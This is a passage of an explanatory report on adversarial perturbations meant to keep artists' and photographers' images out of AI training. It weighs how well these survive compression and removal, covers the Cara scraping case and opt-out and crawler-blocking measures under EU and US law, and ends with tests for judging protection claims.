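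CIFAR-10 pictures are too small for a platform to shrink, so these results leave out the effect of resizing. When Facebook reduces a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 720, each new pixel combines about 31 old ones. If the noise is 8 levels up or down at random in each old pixel, a simple average leaves a typical change of

$$\frac{8}{\sqrt{31}}\approx1.4$$

levels. A tint or a slowly varying pattern keeps its full strength. The protector can avoid this loss by shrinking the picture to the platform's limit first and computing the perturbation afterwards. On X, Dell'Anna and colleagues found that pictures of up to 768 by 768 pixels escaped compression as well as resizing. The drawback is that viewers get a smaller picture.

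A perturbation that survives the upload still has to work during training, when the exploiter's program will probably crop and flip the images at random and mix them with unprotected ones. Unless the owner controls nearly all the images of a subject, they can hope at most that the protected images add little to the model. Older methods may not achieve even that if the exploiter starts from a pretrained network.

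### Routine resizing and recompression

A routine training pipeline processes images again after the platform has compressed them. Training programs usually need images of a fixed size, such as 224 by 224 pixels in the ImageNet experiments or 512 by 512 for Stable Diffusion. Someone who stores millions of pictures may also recompress them to save space. The perturbation must survive the platform's compression, then resizing, and possibly another compression at a setting the protector cannot know. After cropping or resizing, the new 8 by 8 blocks no longer cover the same parts of the picture as the old ones, so noise tuned to particular DCT coefficients may spread to others.

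This exploiter can remove a lot of protection without intending to. Wang, Tian and colleagues found that compression at quality 75, the default of the most widely used JPEG library, raised accuracy by an average of 38 points across four kinds of noise not optimised for JPEG. Including JPEG in the search for noise helped, but the protector would have to guess both the format and the quality.

*DiffUE* (2026) compares JPEG with WebP and HEIC, two newer formats. On ImageNet, accuracy with REM rose from 3 per cent without compression to 33 with JPEG, 37 with HEIC and 43 with WebP. With SEM, a more stable version of error-minimising noise, it rose from 4 per cent to 18 with JPEG, 17 with HEIC and 29 with WebP. WebP also removed the most protection from both methods on CIFAR-10. Quality settings in different formats are not equivalent, so the WebP files may have been more heavily compressed. Still,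 these results are no reason to assume that noise designed to survive JPEG will survive the other formats equally well.

Against this exploiter, the best candidates are patterns that vary slowly across the picture and appear in many images of the same class. Most older noise will lose much of its effect, and an owner cannot check how much because the exploiter's pipeline is private.

### Deliberate removal

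If someone wants to remove a perturbation, it must survive every countermeasure they can combine, including those published after the picture is online. Owners should expect older perturbations to fail against such a person already. The newest ones, such as DUNE and FUSE, are better seen as a delay, because known countermeasures already undo much of their effect.

*DiffUE* may last longer. It alters pictures by encoding and redrawing them with a diffusion autoencoder, instead of adding noise to the pixels. Models trained on the protected pictures reached 14 per cent accuracy with UEraser, a countermeasure that uses strong random augmentation, and 34 per cent with LUE, another way of learning from protected data. With SEM, the next-best protection method, the figures were 82 and 89 per cent. Exploiters have been able to look for a countermeasure designed for *DiffUE* only since July 2026.

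### The case for perturbing anyway

Liu, Chen and Zhang accept that there will always be ways to learn from protected pictures, but argue that protection is a practical victory if an exploiter must put heavy resources into adversarial training and still can't recover full accuracy. In their tests of PIL, a method that uses patterns from a linear classifier, adversarial training against changes of 4 levels gave 83.36 per cent accuracy. This was within about 3 points of the score for clean images under the same training, but 8 points below the score for clean images under ordinary training.

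The heavy computation that adversarial training requires is less of a deterrent when a faster countermeasure exists. JPEG compression at quality 10 takes almost no time and gave 76.71 per cent accuracy for the same noise. It therefore achieved most of what adversarial training did, and an exploiter would need adversarial training only for the last 7 points.

The Glaze team calls its tool a necessary first step that can protect artists while longer-term legal and regulatory efforts take hold. Zhang and colleagues point out that lawsuits and regulation respond to misuse only after it has happened. The Glaze team's comparison with spam filters implies that, in the meantime, a perturbation may be enough to stop a careless collector.

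Owners can also use a perturbation to express refusal. Zhang Jingna, the photographer who founded the artists' platform Cara, makes this argument for weak barriers in general. AsiaOne's *Singapore photographer devastated after 12 million images on anti-AI art platform scraped* (2026) quotes her as writing, "A door not being bank vault-strong isn't an invitation to violate." The argument suits a visible notice better than hidden noise, because a collector who never looks for the noise won't know that the owner has refused.

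### The case against

The most serious objection to perturbations is that they can give image owners false confidence. Cai and colleagues conclude from their filtering experiments that earlier work overestimated how well unlearnable examples protect images. Hönig and colleagues worry that artists who trust Glaze are also overconfident. The danger is greatest for owners who test a perturbation on the original file but not on the copy the platform serves.

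Researchers also disagree about whether people can see changes of 8 levels. Liu, Chen and Zhang follow the common view that they cannot, and Li, Xu and colleagues describe BAIT's patterns of that strength as generally invisible. Wang, Tian and colleagues thought noise of 8 levels was visible and used 4. The noise probably shows first in smooth areas such as sky or skin. The stronger patterns that survive harsh compression are easier to see, so a photographer who sells prints may have to choose between quality and protection.

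Perturbations can also harm people with a good reason to use the images. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (2026) warns of a "huge risk of collateral damage" from campaigns to feed bad data to AI models. That warning applies more to Nightshade than to unlearnable examples, which do little to a model that also has clean data. But a museum or a medical researcher working only with protected pictures could end up with a useless model. The reversible perturbations of Wang, Tian and colleagues would not help a researcher who is legally entitled to use the pictures but has no contact with the owner.

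### Cara and the alternatives to perturbation

Owners can also try to keep collectors away from their files or tell collectors not to use them. Cara, which Zhang Jingna launched in 2023 as a place where artists could post work without a platform using it for AI, did both. Creative Bloq's *The rise of Cara* describes how the site automatically adds NoAI tags, which tell AI companies that the owner does not consent to scraping, and offers Glaze to its users. Cara also had anti-bot measures and a robots.txt file, in which a website lists the crawlers it doesn't want, according to PetaPixel's *Tech Bro Scrapes Anti-AI Photo App Cara, Then Gloats About It* (2026).

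In August 2026 three people scraped it anyway. The Taiwanese journalist 林承志 (2026), in *作品進AI資料集後，創作者怎麼找*, gives the dates:

- On 13 August the first dataset appeared, with about 12 million images.
- On 15 August a second scraper collected about 9 million image addresses.
- On 22 August a third took about 123,000 images, along with users' names, locations, comments and posts.

The first scraper said the job cost less than $10, but it cost Zhang Jingna a few thousand dollars in server fees, Nanda (2026) reports in *Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats*. The scraper later apologised, deleted the data and began working with her on Lantern, a tool to help artists find their pictures in public datasets. In late August, the second dataset was still on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, despite requests to remove it. Hugging Face replied that the dataset contained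 only links to public pictures, not copies.

An owner can delete or replace a picture behind a link before the next person downloads it, but can do nothing about a copied file. A perturbation stays in the copied file even after every other barrier has failed. It is unclear from the news reports how many of the images scraped from Cara carried Glaze or whether anyone trained a model on them, so the case doesn't show how useful that is. PetaPixel points out that 12 million images are far too few to build a general image generator, which needs billions. They are more than enough to imitate individual artists.

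NoAI tags and robots.txt work only if the collector cooperates. Cara states in its FAQ that the tags will not stop unethical scrapers. Large companies are more likely to comply. Patringenaru, of the University of California San Diego, describes a study in which crawlers from big corporations generally respected robots.txt; Bytespider was the one clear exception.

These signals also depend on someone switching them on. The same study looked at 1,100 artists' websites and found that more than three-quarters used outside hosting services, most of which do not let artists edit robots.txt. Squarespace offered a simple switch to block AI crawlers, but only 17 per cent of the artists using Squarespace had turned it on. Yet 75 per cent of professional artists say they want to block such crawlers, according to *Creators Need AI Opt-Out Tools They Can Actually Use* (Hingle, 2026).

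Default settings avoid this problem. Plunkett (2026), in *ArtStation Has New Owners*, reports that the portfolio site ArtStation is making protection against AI training the default.

Access limits depend on technical enforcement instead. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, says in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that it blocks AI training crawlers by default on new domains. Patreon, where fans pay creators directly, now uses Cloudflare to block crawlers from all posts, according to Schonauer's (2026) *Patreon Blocks Crawlers From Stealing Creators' Work for AI Training*. A block works only if the service recognises the crawler. In BGR's *Cloudflare Accuses Perplexity Of Scraping Websites Blocked From AI Scraping*, Cloudflare alleges that the AI search company Perplexity disguised its crawlers to get around such blocks. Perplexity denied this.

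A login or paywall is harder to get past and may carry legal weight. Nanda cites guidelines that Singapore's data protection authority issued in July 2026. Under them, developers may scrape publicly available personal data without consent, but should assess carefully whether data behind a paywall or registration still counts as public. These barriers also deter strangers, and artists often post pictures so that strangers will see them and commission work.

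### What the law adds

A legal reservation of rights works only if the owner finds out about the use and a court or regulator enforces the reservation. In the European Union, Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, unless the owner has expressly reserved that right. For online material, the reservation should be machine-readable. Zhang and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to honour such reservations and to publish summaries of their training content.

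A perturbation alone is unlikely to count as a reservation of rights, because ordinary software cannot read it as a refusal. An owner in the EU should therefore add a machine-readable notice even to perturbed pictures. Under Article 3 of the same directive, owners cannot reserve their rights against research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that mine works for scientific research. A perturbation hinders these users too, which strengthens the objection about legitimate research.

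The US copyright statute has no equivalent opt-out. Whether training on someone's pictures is lawful depends largely on fair use, which courts assess case by case. Nanda describes scraping public data for AI training as not clearly illegal in the United States.

Removing a perturbation might also raise the question of circumvention, because both legal systems protect some technical measures against it. Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act forbids bypassing a measure that controls access to a work, defined as one that normally requires information or a process authorised by the owner for access to the work. Anyone can view a perturbed picture on a public page, so the perturbation fits this definition poorly. For measures that protect against copying rather than access, the section bans dealing in circumvention tools but not circumvention itself.

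Article 6 of the EU's 2001 copyright directive is broader, covering effective measures designed to prevent or restrict uses that the owner has not authorised. It mentions transformation of the work as one kind of protection, and a protector could argue that a perturbation qualifies. The exploiter could reply that the perturbation prevents neither copying nor training and only makes the resulting model worse, or that it is not effective if ordinary JPEG compression removes it.

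The directive also requires that the person knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that they were circumventing the measure. Someone whose pipeline recompresses every image would probably not meet that condition, but someone using a tool built to strip a particular perturbation might. It is uncertain how a court would apply either law to perturbations, and an owner should not rely on this kind of claim.

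### Tests for a protection claim

Before relying on a perturbation, an owner can check whether its developers have tested it in the following ways:

- **Several JPEG qualities.** The tests should run from about 95, typical of a good upload, down to 10, and include unprotected images compressed in the same way. They should identify the quality at which protection starts to fail. WebP and HEIC deserve the same treatment.
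- **Greyscale.** Developers should test conversion to greyscale both alone and before JPEG compression, because some noise survives one treatment but not the other.
- **Combined countermeasures.** Someone who knows how the perturbation works should choose the combination most likely to remove it. The result that matters is the highest accuracy the exploiter can reach, not the average over all the countermeasures.
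- **Partial coverage.** Developers should protect different shares of the training set and compare each result with training on the clean images alone. This reveals whether the protected pictures contributed anything.
- **Pretrained models.** The tests should include networks whose weights the protector did not use to compute the noise, some of them with frozen early layers.
- **Full-size images.** Developers should perturb photographs several thousand pixels wide, post them on real platforms, download them and train on the downloaded copies.
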